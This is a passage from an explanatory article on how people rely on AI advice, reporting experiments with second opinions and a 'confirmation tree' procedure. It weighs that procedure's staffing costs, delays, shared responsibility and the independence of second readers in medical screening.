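Chance could explain a change of this size. Participants relied on the AI less when the other worker disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but they did not rely on it more when the other worker agreed. They also took longer when the other workers often disagreed with the AI. The effects were similar in a second experiment, in which the researchers attributed the extra opinions to another AI.

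The contrast with the confirmation tree suggests that an extra opinion helps more when a rule determines how it is used. But many of the extra opinions here were poor, and good colleagues might have helped more. The published agreement rates imply that workers who usually agreed with the AI were right on about 72% of the reviews, while the other two groups were right on about 52% and 42%.

Letting people request the extra opinion looked more promising. In a third experiment, 31 participants asked at least once for the opinion of someone who usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without that option, and they did not reject significantly more of its correct answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. Most participants never asked for an opinion, and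 confident experts might not either.

### What it costs to involve someone else

Whether the confirmation tree needs more staff depends on what it replaces. In the medical datasets, it required a second person in 20% to 35% of cases. A department where one doctor reads each scan would need 200 to 350 extra readings per 1,000 cases. A service that already has two readers for every case could save work by replacing one of them with an AI. In the datasets from Berger and colleagues' earlier paper, the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote of three people.

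Finding a second person also takes time. Waiting may be acceptable for a routine mammogram, but a doctor treating sepsis may have to act before a colleague is free. A service could limit the procedure to decisions that can wait, or have the first doctor start urgent treatment while someone else reviews the case.

Responsibility is harder to divide. Berger and colleagues point out that at least one person always supports the final answer, so the AI never overrules everyone. But when the second doctor, who has never met the patient, agrees with the AI, the first doctor may have to explain the diagnosis to the patient without believing it. If both doctors assume that someone else will catch a mistake, each may check less carefully. Liu and Wu suspected something similar among the physicians who shared responsibility with the AI's developers.

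The second doctor may also know less about the patient. Everyone in the datasets judged the same image, video or text, but in a clinic the first doctor may have examined the patient and noticed something that isn't in the record. Sending the second doctor the facts of the examination would help, as long as the message left out the first doctor's conclusion.

Working services may not keep the second judgment independent either. The arbitration pairs in the London breast-screening study saw both the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks, and rejected most of the AI's correct warnings about later cancers. The confirmation tree would hide both opinions, but a doctor who receives only disputed cases would still know that each one is difficult. Nobody in the ten datasets worked under that condition, so it would take a trial in a working service to show whether the advantage remains.
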